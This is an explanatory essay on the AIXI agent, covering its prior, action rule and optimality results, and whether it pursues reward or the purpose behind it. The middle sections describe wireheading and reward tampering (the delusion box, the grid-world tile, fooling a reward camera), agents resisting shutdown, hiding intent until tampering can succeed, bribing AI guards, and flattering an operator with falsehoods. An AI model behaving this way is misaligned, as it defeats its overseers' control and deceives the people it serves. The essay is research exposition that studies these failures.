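# AIXI and the problem of goals: reward, utility, embedded agents and limited computation

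## What is AIXI, and in what sense does it have a goal?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It specifies which action an agent with unlimited computing power would take at each step to maximize the reward it expects from a world it does not yet know. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of each possible response from the world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, gives predictions about data from an unknown source. AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictions in place of the known probabilities that decision theory requires.

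No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful because it is defined exactly enough to prove things about. Jan Leike, in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), advises reading it as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning as an abstraction from whatever a strong AI may turn out to be, not a plan for building one. Hutter's first paper offered the theory as a formal solution to the problem of "unknown goal and environment". The environment has a clear mathematical meaning, but the goal is harder to define because the agent's only information about it is a number called the reward, which doesn't include the reason someone sent it.

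### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

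The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action.

These definitions assume very little. Most reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that the world has finitely many states, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike drops all of these assumptions. The last one holds in an Atari game, where a player who loses can start again, but not for a robot that drives off a cliff. The remaining assumptions, that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts and that rewards stay within fixed bounds, are mostly technical.

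### A prior over programs

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it needs a starting weight for each candidate. The candidates are programs for a universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts is a hypothesis about the world. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, which is the chance that ℓ(*q*) tosses of a fair coin spell out exactly that program. These weights, which halve with every additional bit, form the universal prior. It gives simpler explanations more weight, as William of Ockham advised, and keeps every explanation that fits the data, as Epicurus advised.

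To see how the weights change, suppose an agent stands in a greenhouse with two levers, and a gardener gives it a reward of 1 whenever the plants get water. The agent considers only three hypotheses, whose program lengths are invented and much shorter than real ones would be.

| Program | What it predicts | Length | Weight | Share at the start | After left pays 1 | After left pays 1 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
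| A | Left pays 1, right pays 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 8/9 | 16/17 |
| B | Left pays 0, right pays 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Either lever pays 1 or 0 with equal chance | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/17 |

The update is Bayes' rule, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), write as

$$w_\nu \leftarrow \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}\,w_\nu .$$

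Here *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the weight of hypothesis ν, ν(*e*) is the probability it gave to the percept *e* that arrived, and ξ(*e*) is the probability the weighted mixture gave to it. Before the first pull, the mixture's probability that left pays 1 is 4/7 · 1 + 2/7 · 0 + 1/7 · 1/2 = 9/14. When the reward arrives, A's weight rises from 4/7 to 8/9, B's falls to 0, and C's falls from 1/7 to 1/9 because C gave the reward a probability of only 1/2. If the third pull then paid 0, A's weight would also fall to 0, and C would have all the weight.

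### The rule for choosing an action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that, given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, prints exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* in question. The part of the sequence before cycle *k* has already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else, and AIXI learns only through this exclusion. Unlike the table above, the formula doesn't divide by the total remaining weight. Dividing would scale every action's score by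 the same factor and leave the highest-scoring action unchanged. Every program here is deterministic, but the formula can still handle noise, because a coin-tossing world like C amounts to a mixture of many deterministic worlds, one for each way the coins might fall.

The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, maximising and summing alternate because the agent chooses *a*<sub>k</sub>, sees the resulting percept, and only then chooses its next action. It can therefore plan different second actions for different first percepts. The result is a tree of possible futures like the one a chess program searches, except that it uses a weighted average of the environment's responses in place of the opponent's best reply. In the greenhouse, with one cycle to go, the tree has a single layer. Left has an expected reward of 9/14 and right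 5/14, so the agent pulls left.

The usual alternative to choosing a fixed lifetime *m* is to discount rewards, multiplying the reward in cycle *t* by a factor γ<sub>t</sub>, where the factors have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting, γ<sub>t</sub> = γ<sup>t</sup> for some γ below 1. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the sum of the remaining factors. Discounting sets an effective horizon. With γ = 0.95, about 95% of the weight falls within the next 59 cycles. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that no discounting scheme is uniquely correct, so someone still has to choose how far ahead the agent should look.

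The choice of γ affects what the agent learns as well as what it does. Add a fourth program to the greenhouse, D, which is ten bits long. Under D, as under A, the left lever gives a reward of 1, but the right lever waters the entire garden and gives 5. D starts with 1/256 of A's weight. As long as the agent pulls left, the two programs predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Trying the right lever once would show which of the two is wrong. If A is true, the trial loses a reward of 1 in a single cycle, which is a fraction 1 − γ of the total value. If D is true, it gains 4 in every cycle from then on. The trial is worthwhile only if 256(1 − γ) is less than 4, so γ must be above about 0.984. An agent with γ = 0.99 tries the right lever. An agent with γ = 0.95 pulls left forever, which is correct by its own criterion.

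### Programs that fall silent

The phrase "every program" includes programs that print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can filter these out. A list of all the hypotheses therefore has to include the defective ones.

This costs the mixture one of the ordinary properties of probability. If ν(*x*) is the probability that the sequence begins with *x*, then the probabilities of all the one-symbol continuations of *x* ought to add up to ν(*x*). For a program that may fall silent they can add up to less. A function that obeys only this weaker condition is a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

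$$L_\nu(x) := \nu(x)-\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example with strings of zeros and ones. Let ν be 1 for the empty string and 2<sup>−ℓ(*x*)−1</sup> for any longer string *x*. The probability that a sequence starts with 0 is then 1/4, and the probability that it starts with 1 is also 1/4. These add up to only 1/2, so half the probability is lost at the first symbol. None is lost after that.

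The hypotheses are also all computable in a weak sense. One can run all programs side by side and add a program's weight to the estimate for *x* as soon as it prints *x*. The estimate never falls and approaches the true value from below, but one never knows how close it is. Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable, and strictly speaking, AIXI's hypothesis class consists of the lower semicomputable environments.

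The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of death. If a hypothesis stops, the rewards stop, as if the agent had entered a state where every later reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how this affects behaviour. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has an expected value of 1 and always taking action 2 has an expected value of only 2/3. The missing probability can equally be interpreted as ignorance, where the hypothesis has run out of predictions but the world goes on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

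The one-line formula is slightly wrong. Its last sum includes only programs that print all *m* percepts, so a program that stops printing one cycle before the end contributes nothing, even for the rewards it did predict. Leike showed that this version does not correctly maximise expected reward, and uses one that weights each reward by the probability of reaching that cycle. Leike calls this a minor technical correction, and it does not change the reading of the formula given above.

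### What the theorems promise

No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's when the expectation is taken over all the hypotheses, weighted by the universal prior. This property is called Bayes-optimality, and it holds almost by construction because the action rule maximises exactly that quantity. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. For example, if D is the true program, the agent with γ = 0.95 collects 1 per cycle for ever when it could have collected 5.

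If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with positive weight, then with probability one the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. This guarantee applies only to the actions the agent takes, not to those it passes over. The greenhouse agent, for example, is right about the left lever. Laurent Orseau proved that this gap affects AIXI itself, since there are computable environments in which its value never converges to the best achievable.

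Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in one. But Leike's thesis shows that every policy has this property, even one that always pulls the same lever, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. For any policy and any rival that might beat it, there is a history after which the two act differently. An environment can play out this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the original policy would and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class of environments being considered, and the rival does worse in it.

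AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior, and the prior depends on the machine *U*. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so the choice of *U* changes the weights by at most a constant factor. But that factor can be enormous, since an interpreter of 100 bits allows a difference of 2<sup>100</sup>. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a sufficiently perverse choice of *U*, AIXI never comes to act optimally. Leike concludes that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence". That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than Hutter's 2012 description of AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem.

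### Two idealisations

AIXI is incomputable. Its action rule sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A real program could at best produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, without any signal that they have settled. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all computable, at least in the weak sense above, and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis contains AIXI.

AIXI is also a dualistic agent, meaning that its definition places it outside its environment and lets it interact with that environment only through actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines with two tapes between them. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. This model is accurate for a program that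 plays chess or Go. But a robot computes its actions on hardware that is part of the world, and the model cannot represent events such as damage to the robot's own memory.

### Three things "goal" can mean

Hutter's 2003 article uses the word "goal" in two ways. In the introduction, Hutter writes, "The goal of AI systems should be to be useful to humans." After presenting the formal model, he writes that "the goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards". He connects the two by assuming that humans will give out the rewards. Humans will eventually be the agent's environment, he writes, and they want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

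Of these goals, only received reward appears in the equation. It is the number *r* in each percept, and AIXI pursues it by definition, wherever it comes from.

The purpose is what the designers hoped to achieve by giving the reward, which in the greenhouse is healthy plants. No symbol in the equation stands for the plants. The gardener's rewards are at best evidence about the plants, and the agent is not instructed to treat them as evidence. The same difficulty arises when people design incentives for each other badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on this problem, the folly of "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

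A utility function is a formula that the designers write into the agent to score histories, whereas a reward arrives from outside. Aslanides and colleagues define the agent's objective in this general form, as a function *u* of the history, and recover ordinary reward by setting *u* equal to the latest *r*. Other utility functions need no reward. Knowledge-seeking agents score a history by how much it reduces their uncertainty about which environment they are in. The greenhouse agent might count the cycles in which a moisture sensor reads above some level. That reading is only a proxy for the state of the plants, so a utility function can fail to capture the designers' purpose, just as a reward can.

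From here on, an agent respects a goal if it pursues the goal's purpose, meaning what the designers were trying to achieve when they gave the reward or wrote the utility function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets a similar standard for solving the alignment problem, which is to produce a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. High reward doesn't prove that an agent respects the goal. As long as the gardener pays only for plants that actually have water, an agent that pursues the payments and an agent that pursues the plants' health may pull the same levers. They behave differently once they find a way to get paid while the plants dry out.

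## Would AIXI pursue the purpose behind its reward, or the reward itself?

AIXI chooses actions only by their expected reward, so it would let the plants dry out and take control of how its reward is delivered if it expected more reward from that than from pulling levers. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets high reward by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) recounts the 1950s experiments that gave wireheading its name. Rats repeatedly pressed a lever that activated a wire in their brains' reward circuitry, even when they could have been eating.

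The definition does not settle whether AIXI would expect more reward from interference than from honest work. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue briefly that it would. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since reward does arrive this way, that hypothesis should come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then give AIXI control of the key, AIXI would find that policy and follow it. The forum LessWrong (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with an earlier argument for the same conclusion.

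The weak step in the argument is the claim about dominance. As long as the gardener gives reward honestly, "reward follows the gardener's key" and "reward follows healthy plants" predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change, as with programs A and D in the greenhouse. The argument also needs evidence that separates the two hypotheses and a way for AIXI to interfere with the reward.

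### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the agent the means to alter its own observations. The paper splits the environment into an ordinary inner environment and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent. The agent chooses a function *d*, which the box applies to each observation from the inner environment, and the agent receives only the result. At the start, *d* leaves observations unchanged. Every action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, so using the box takes no time away from other work. The inner environment cannot read *d*, so nobody in it can notice the deception and respond.

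Ring and Orseau then ask which of four agents would use the box. All four plan as AIXI does, over a weighted mixture of programs, but they score histories differently.

The reward-maximising agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. How sure must it be that a box exists? Let *P* be its probability for that, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, since it yields 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that honest work always earns 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

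$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent needs to be about 71% sure if honest work earns 0.6 on average, and about 95% sure if it earns 0.95.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations pass a test of success, and the value of that utility halves with every step of delay. The agent uses the box to print the shortest series of observations that passes the test. If forging success takes 3 steps and doing the real job takes 10, forging is worth at least *P* · 2<sup>−3</sup> and the real job is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. The agent therefore forges success as soon as *P* exceeds 1/128.

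The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Such a predictor makes roughly one error per bit of the true hypothesis, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose that a full description of the inner environment has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, and all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>. After about 10 errors, the agent is confident that there is a box, while learning the inner environment could still take about 90 more. It has the box print something predictable, and from then on it observes only the box's output.

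Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It seeks histories that its prior made improbable, because these rule out the most hypotheses. Output that the agent wrote itself rules out no hypotheses about the inner environment, and the box blocks real observations while it is printing. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best design for a general AI. But it pursues the gardener's purpose only if the gardener wanted information. It is also easy to distract. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) placed a source of random noise next to the starting point of two knowledge-seekers that prefer improbable percepts in this way. Both stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which scored percepts by how much they changed its beliefs about the environment, ignored the noise and explored normally.

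Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments". Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, confirms that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. For example, the claim about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard also points out that the arguments work for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's.

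The biggest gap in applying Ring and Orseau's argument to AIXI concerns exploration. They assume that the agent has already explored until *P* is as high as the argument requires, but AIXI doesn't always explore that much. The greenhouse agent with γ = 0.95 never tries the right lever. If that lever operated a delusion box, the agent would never find out, and it would keep relying on the gardener's payments only by luck.

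### A tile in a grid world

AIXIjs, software by Aslanides, runs small variants of AIXI in a web browser, and one of its demonstrations shows wireheading. The agent is in a grid maze that contains a dispenser, a tile that gives reward, and a blue tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent has stepped on the blue tile, every percept carries the largest reward the programming language can safely represent, about 10<sup>16</sup>.

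The agent, called AIξ, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as AIXI does, but over a limited set of hypotheses. It plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures, because searching all of them would take too long. At first it explores normally, looking for the dispenser. When it comes within six steps of the blue tile, it stops searching and goes straight to the tile. After that, all actions earn the same enormous reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

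Aslanides presents this as an illustration and gives no statistics for it. The agent heads for the blue tile before it has stood on one, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration shows only that an AIXI-like planner will take a shortcut it knows about. Neither the blue tile nor the delusion box explains how an agent that has only earned reward without tampering would come to expect more reward from tampering.

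### The display and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box gives the designers a perfect measure of what they want, which nobody has in reality, so anything that goes wrong in the example can't be due to their choice of measure.

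Two hypotheses now fit the agent's whole history. Under the display hypothesis, reward equals the number on the display, and the agent can get a high reward only if the world is good. Under the camera hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera sees, so showing the camera a card with a 1 on it would also produce a high reward. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the display is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the display and the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the display hypothesis.

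No observation could show the agent the reverse, that the camera's reading is not what counts, because everything it learns about its goal reaches it through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

Is the test worth its cost? Suppose that the agent has 1,000 steps to live and that honest work earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 600. The test costs the whole reward of one step and reveals whether only the camera's reading counts. If it does, tampering earns 1 in each of the 999 remaining steps. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to work at 0.6. For an agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability *p*, testing is worth

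$$999\,p+599.4\,(1-p).$$

At *p* = 20%, this comes to about 680, against 600 for never testing. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6/399.6, so testing gives a higher expected reward at any credence above about 0.15%. An agent that had to commit to tampering for all 1,000 steps without a test would need a credence of 60%. Most of the argument's force comes from this difference, because an agent can think tampering is worth one step to test even if it doesn't believe that tampering works.

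Under the universal prior, these credences depend on program length. If the camera hypothesis takes two bits more to write down than the display hypothesis, its share is 20%. An agent with 1,000 steps to live would run the test if the difference were up to 9 bits, and an agent with a million steps would run it at up to 19. The limit rises slowly with lifespan because each extra bit requires twice as many steps.

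The example also shows why good behaviour so far is weak evidence of alignment. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers', on a common scale, along the histories that the agent's actual policy produces. By this measure, the reward is perfectly aligned while the agent leaves the camera alone, but badly misaligned once the agent holds up a card. Comparing the reward with the state of the world would reveal no problem in histories where the agent doesn't fool the camera.

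### Six assumptions

The argument has six assumptions, and if any of them fails, a particular step of the argument fails too. Cohen goes through the assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | Example of a case where it fails | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | A policy that trial and error has shaped for one narrow task | The agent never considers the camera hypothesis, so it has nothing to test |
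| 2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | An agent that always prepares for the worst plausible outcome | The agent considers both hypotheses but runs no test, even where one would pay |
| 3. The agent has no overwhelming initial bias towards the display hypothesis | A chess program | The agent treats the display hypothesis as settled |
| 4. Testing costs little compared with the reward at stake | An agent that plans only a few steps ahead | The test costs more than the information is worth |
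| 5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward | An agent in a sealed room that can only display text | The agent learns that only the camera counts, but honest work is still the best way to raise the reading |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent if winning is possible | People who reliably detect and stop tampering | The agent expects to lose, so an attempt is worth less than honest work |

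AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its planning accounts for what it would learn from a test.

Assumption 3 depends on the environment and on the universal machine *U*. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis. The rival hypothesis has to describe a planet with a computer on it that evaluates chess games, which takes far more than the 9 or 19 extra bits that the example allows. Cohen expects even a very advanced chess program to ignore the rival hypothesis. An agent that works in the wider world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured the difference in bits, and a sufficiently odd choice of *U* could make it arbitrarily large.

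One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the right answer during training by holding paper in front of the camera and pressing a button to signal that the resulting reward is invalid. Cohen replied that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would still fit the training data, namely that reward equals what the camera sees except while someone presses the button. But each such exception makes the hypothesis more complex, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could add enough exceptions to create the overwhelming bias that assumption 3 rules out.

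The most alarming conclusions depend on assumptions 5 and 6, which are about the world. An agent with a long horizon that people can switch off has a reason to stop them, even if it only wants to look at a card with a 1 on it. The agent on Aslanides's grid seems harmless after it reaches the blue tile, but nothing on that grid can switch it off. Similarly, when Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they found that, under some simplifying conditions, a reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

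Cohen and Hutter argue in an article that The Decoder republished that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. AIXI's action rule picks the highest-scoring action however small its lead, so a tiny gain in security would be enough reason to take more energy. But Cohen also says in the interview that an agent almost certain of its reward has reason to avoid anything untried, such as taking apart its own computer, in case something goes wrong. The same caution might stop it well short of using all that energy. Competition with people over the off switch would already be a serious problem, and predicting it requires much weaker assumptions than predicting competition over all the energy on Earth.

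### Costs, short horizons and secure channels

The worked example assumes that tampering loses the agent no reward and always succeeds. Suppose instead that taking control of the camera takes 100 steps, during which the agent gets no reward, and succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, people switch the agent off. After the test, the expected reward is 899*s* from an attempt and 599.4 from honest work, so the agent tries only if *s* is above about two thirds. In a much longer life the 100 lost steps stop mattering, but *s* still has to be above 0.6, the share of the maximum reward that the agent can get honestly. If that share were 0.95, *s* would have to be above 0.95. The risk of getting caught therefore still deters an agent with a very long life, and it is a stronger deterrent the more reward the agent can get honestly.

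This kind of deterrence lasts only until *s* is high enough. An agent that expects to get stronger can work honestly until then, and in the meantime nobody can tell it from an agent that respects the goal. Cohen also argues that doing anything visibly wrong without being able to prevent a shutdown would be a poor plan for getting reward, so one shouldn't expect small warnings first. Likewise, if people would notice the piece of paper and respond, the agent would lose far more than one step by running the test. Cohen assumes that a brilliant agent would find an experiment that loses it little. This assumption about the environment is likely to hold if the environment is rich, but it doesn't follow from AIXI's definition.

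Assumption 4 can fail when the agent's horizon is short. If the agent has *m* steps left and honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, the test is worth running only when *p* is above 1.5/(*m* − 1). An agent with a credence of 20% runs the test if it has nine steps left, but not if it has eight. With two steps left, no credence is high enough. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts.

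But this protects only against tampering that takes longer than the horizon. The delusion box works within a single step, so even an agent that maximises only its next reward would use it. On Aslanides's grid, an agent with a horizon of six steps behaved as intended until it wandered within six steps of the blue tile. Cohen considers an agent that maximises reward over one hour. If it could break the clock that ends the hour, it could go on collecting reward, so the protection depends on how long it would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would take to overpower anyone.

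The remaining reply is that people could secure the channel, for instance with tamper-proof wiring. Cohen answers that the argument already assumes tampering is very hard, perhaps as hard as taking over the world, and that an advanced enough agent might still manage it. Using other AI systems as guards doesn't obviously help. If the guards also maximise reward, the agent can offer them a secure supply of maximum reward for not interfering, and they have no reason to refuse. A forum post, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, argues that if people can only control an agent by rewarding its behaviour, its incentive to seize the reward persists however long they keep control.

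The most careful version of the reply combines a secure channel with a short horizon. Cohen and colleagues described it in 2021 as BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. It maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it is maximising, so taking over the world would not increase that reward. The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes.

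Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's model of the world eventually reflects that events outside the room don't affect its reward. The proof requires a prior that penalises hypotheses for using memory, and a further formal assumption, for which they offer some empirical support. The result holds only in the limit, so early on the agent might still favour a mistaken hypothesis under which the outside world matters. Like AIXI, the design is far beyond what any computer could run.

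Inside the room, the agent still pursues reward. If a flattering falsehood would please the operator more reliably than the truth, the agent has an incentive to tell it. Cohen calls this "Seems bad, but not a disaster", because the damage is limited to the operator's mind and people can adjust the design and try again. The room may well be good enough as a safety measure, but it does not make the agent prefer a true answer to a pleasing one. To do that, the designers would have to change what the agent maximises, for instance by replacing the reward with a utility function of their own.

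## What happens if reward is replaced by a utility function over histories?

The smallest change of this kind leaves the rest of AIXI alone. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), proposed removing the sum of rewards from AIXI's action rule and putting in its place a function *u* that gives a single score to the whole history:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

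Here *e* is a percept, which no longer has to contain a reward, and *U* is still the universal machine.

In Heinisch's example, an agent that gets a reward whenever Bob pushes a button might threaten or deceive him. An agent with its own utility function has no reward button to control. If the greenhouse agent's *u* counts the cycles in which a moisture sensor reads above 30%, the agent gains nothing by seizing control of the gardener's rewards.

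However, the designers have to write *u* down before the agent starts, whereas the gardener could look at the plants each day and judge. Heinisch called the approach strictly harder than using rewards but also strictly safer, partly because ordinary reward is the special case in which *u* adds up the rewards. That special case shows only that the designers lose no options, and any gain in safety depends on the *u* they pick.

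Knowledge-seeking agents have utility functions of this kind, and they have unusually strong guarantees. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proves that, for a certain class of horizons, such an agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run by the standard of its own utility function, a guarantee AIXI lacks. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, describes a later version for noisy worlds that learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids traps it could never leave. The greenhouse agent with γ = 0.95 never found out what the right lever does, but a knowledge-seeker would have pulled it to see. A knowledge-seeker's goal is to learn, so its goal never gives it a reason to stop exploring, an advantage that an agent whose goal is healthy plants doesn't have.

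### Why the utility function must be continuous

Heinisch's rule has a last cycle, *m*. Wyeth and Hutter let the agent's life go on without end, so their *u* has to score endless histories. Because some hypotheses fall silent, it has to score histories that stop as well. The value of a policy π is its expected score over all of these:

$$V^{\pi}_{u}=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}u(h)\,L(h)+\int_{h\ \text{endless}}u(h)\,dP(h)$$

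*L*(*h*) is the semimeasure loss at *h*, interpreted as the probability that the history ends at *h*. *P* gives the probabilities of infinite histories. The agent's mixture of hypotheses and the policy π together determine both. The generalised AIXI follows the policy with the highest value, and it reduces to ordinary AIXI when *u*(*h*) is the discounted sum of the rewards in *h*.

But there may be no policy with the highest value. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it first takes action 1. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so acting one step later always gives more. Never acting gives 0. Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), had described almost the same case and pointed out that an agent following an AIXI-like rule would wait forever and get 0,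 because waiting has the better prospects at every step.

No amount of waiting narrows down the final score, which could still be 0 or almost 1 after a million steps. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require *u* to be continuous. This means that for any infinite history and any margin of error, there is a point after which nothing that happens can change the score by more than that margin.

To see why this is enough, take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best achievable. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, we can choose policies from the sequence that agree for more and more steps and so converge to a limit policy. If *u* is continuous, the limit policy's value is the limit of their values, so it is a best policy. In the waiting example, *u* is not continuous. The policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on converge to "never act", but their values approach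 1 and its value is 0.

Discounting fixes the example because rewards far in the future then have almost no weight. With γ = 0.95, the best time to act is step 5, which is worth about 0.62. For designers who reject continuity, Mennen offers a fallback in which the agent chooses a tiny number ε at the start, picks any policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable, and follows it forever.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. For example, a utility function might be 1 if the moisture sensor never reads dry and 0 otherwise. This function is not continuous, because no finite run of good readings guarantees a utility of 1, but it still has a best policy.

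### Unbounded utilities

When there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is automatically bounded. Designers might prefer an unlimited scale, on which twice as many healthy plants always count for twice as much. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that an agent like AIXI cannot use one to compare policies, given these assumptions:

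- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of percepts.
- For any number, however large, a program can find a series of percepts that fits the history so far and guarantees a utility of at least that number.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined.

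The proof compares the size of the numbers that programs can describe with the penalty for program length. Suppose that utility is the number of healthy plants that the percepts report. The expression 9^(9^9) takes only a few symbols to write but has about 370 million digits when written out. A program that reports this many plants might be a few hundred bits long, so the prior divides its weight by something like 2<sup>300</sup>, which has only 91 digits. More generally, the largest number that the first *n* programs can print exceeds any given computable function of *n* for infinitely many *n*. The second assumption keeps the penalty within a computable limit. Utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

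More experience doesn't help the agent. However long its history, some programs match all of it and output the enormous number next, and Bayes' rule never lowers their weights below their prior values.

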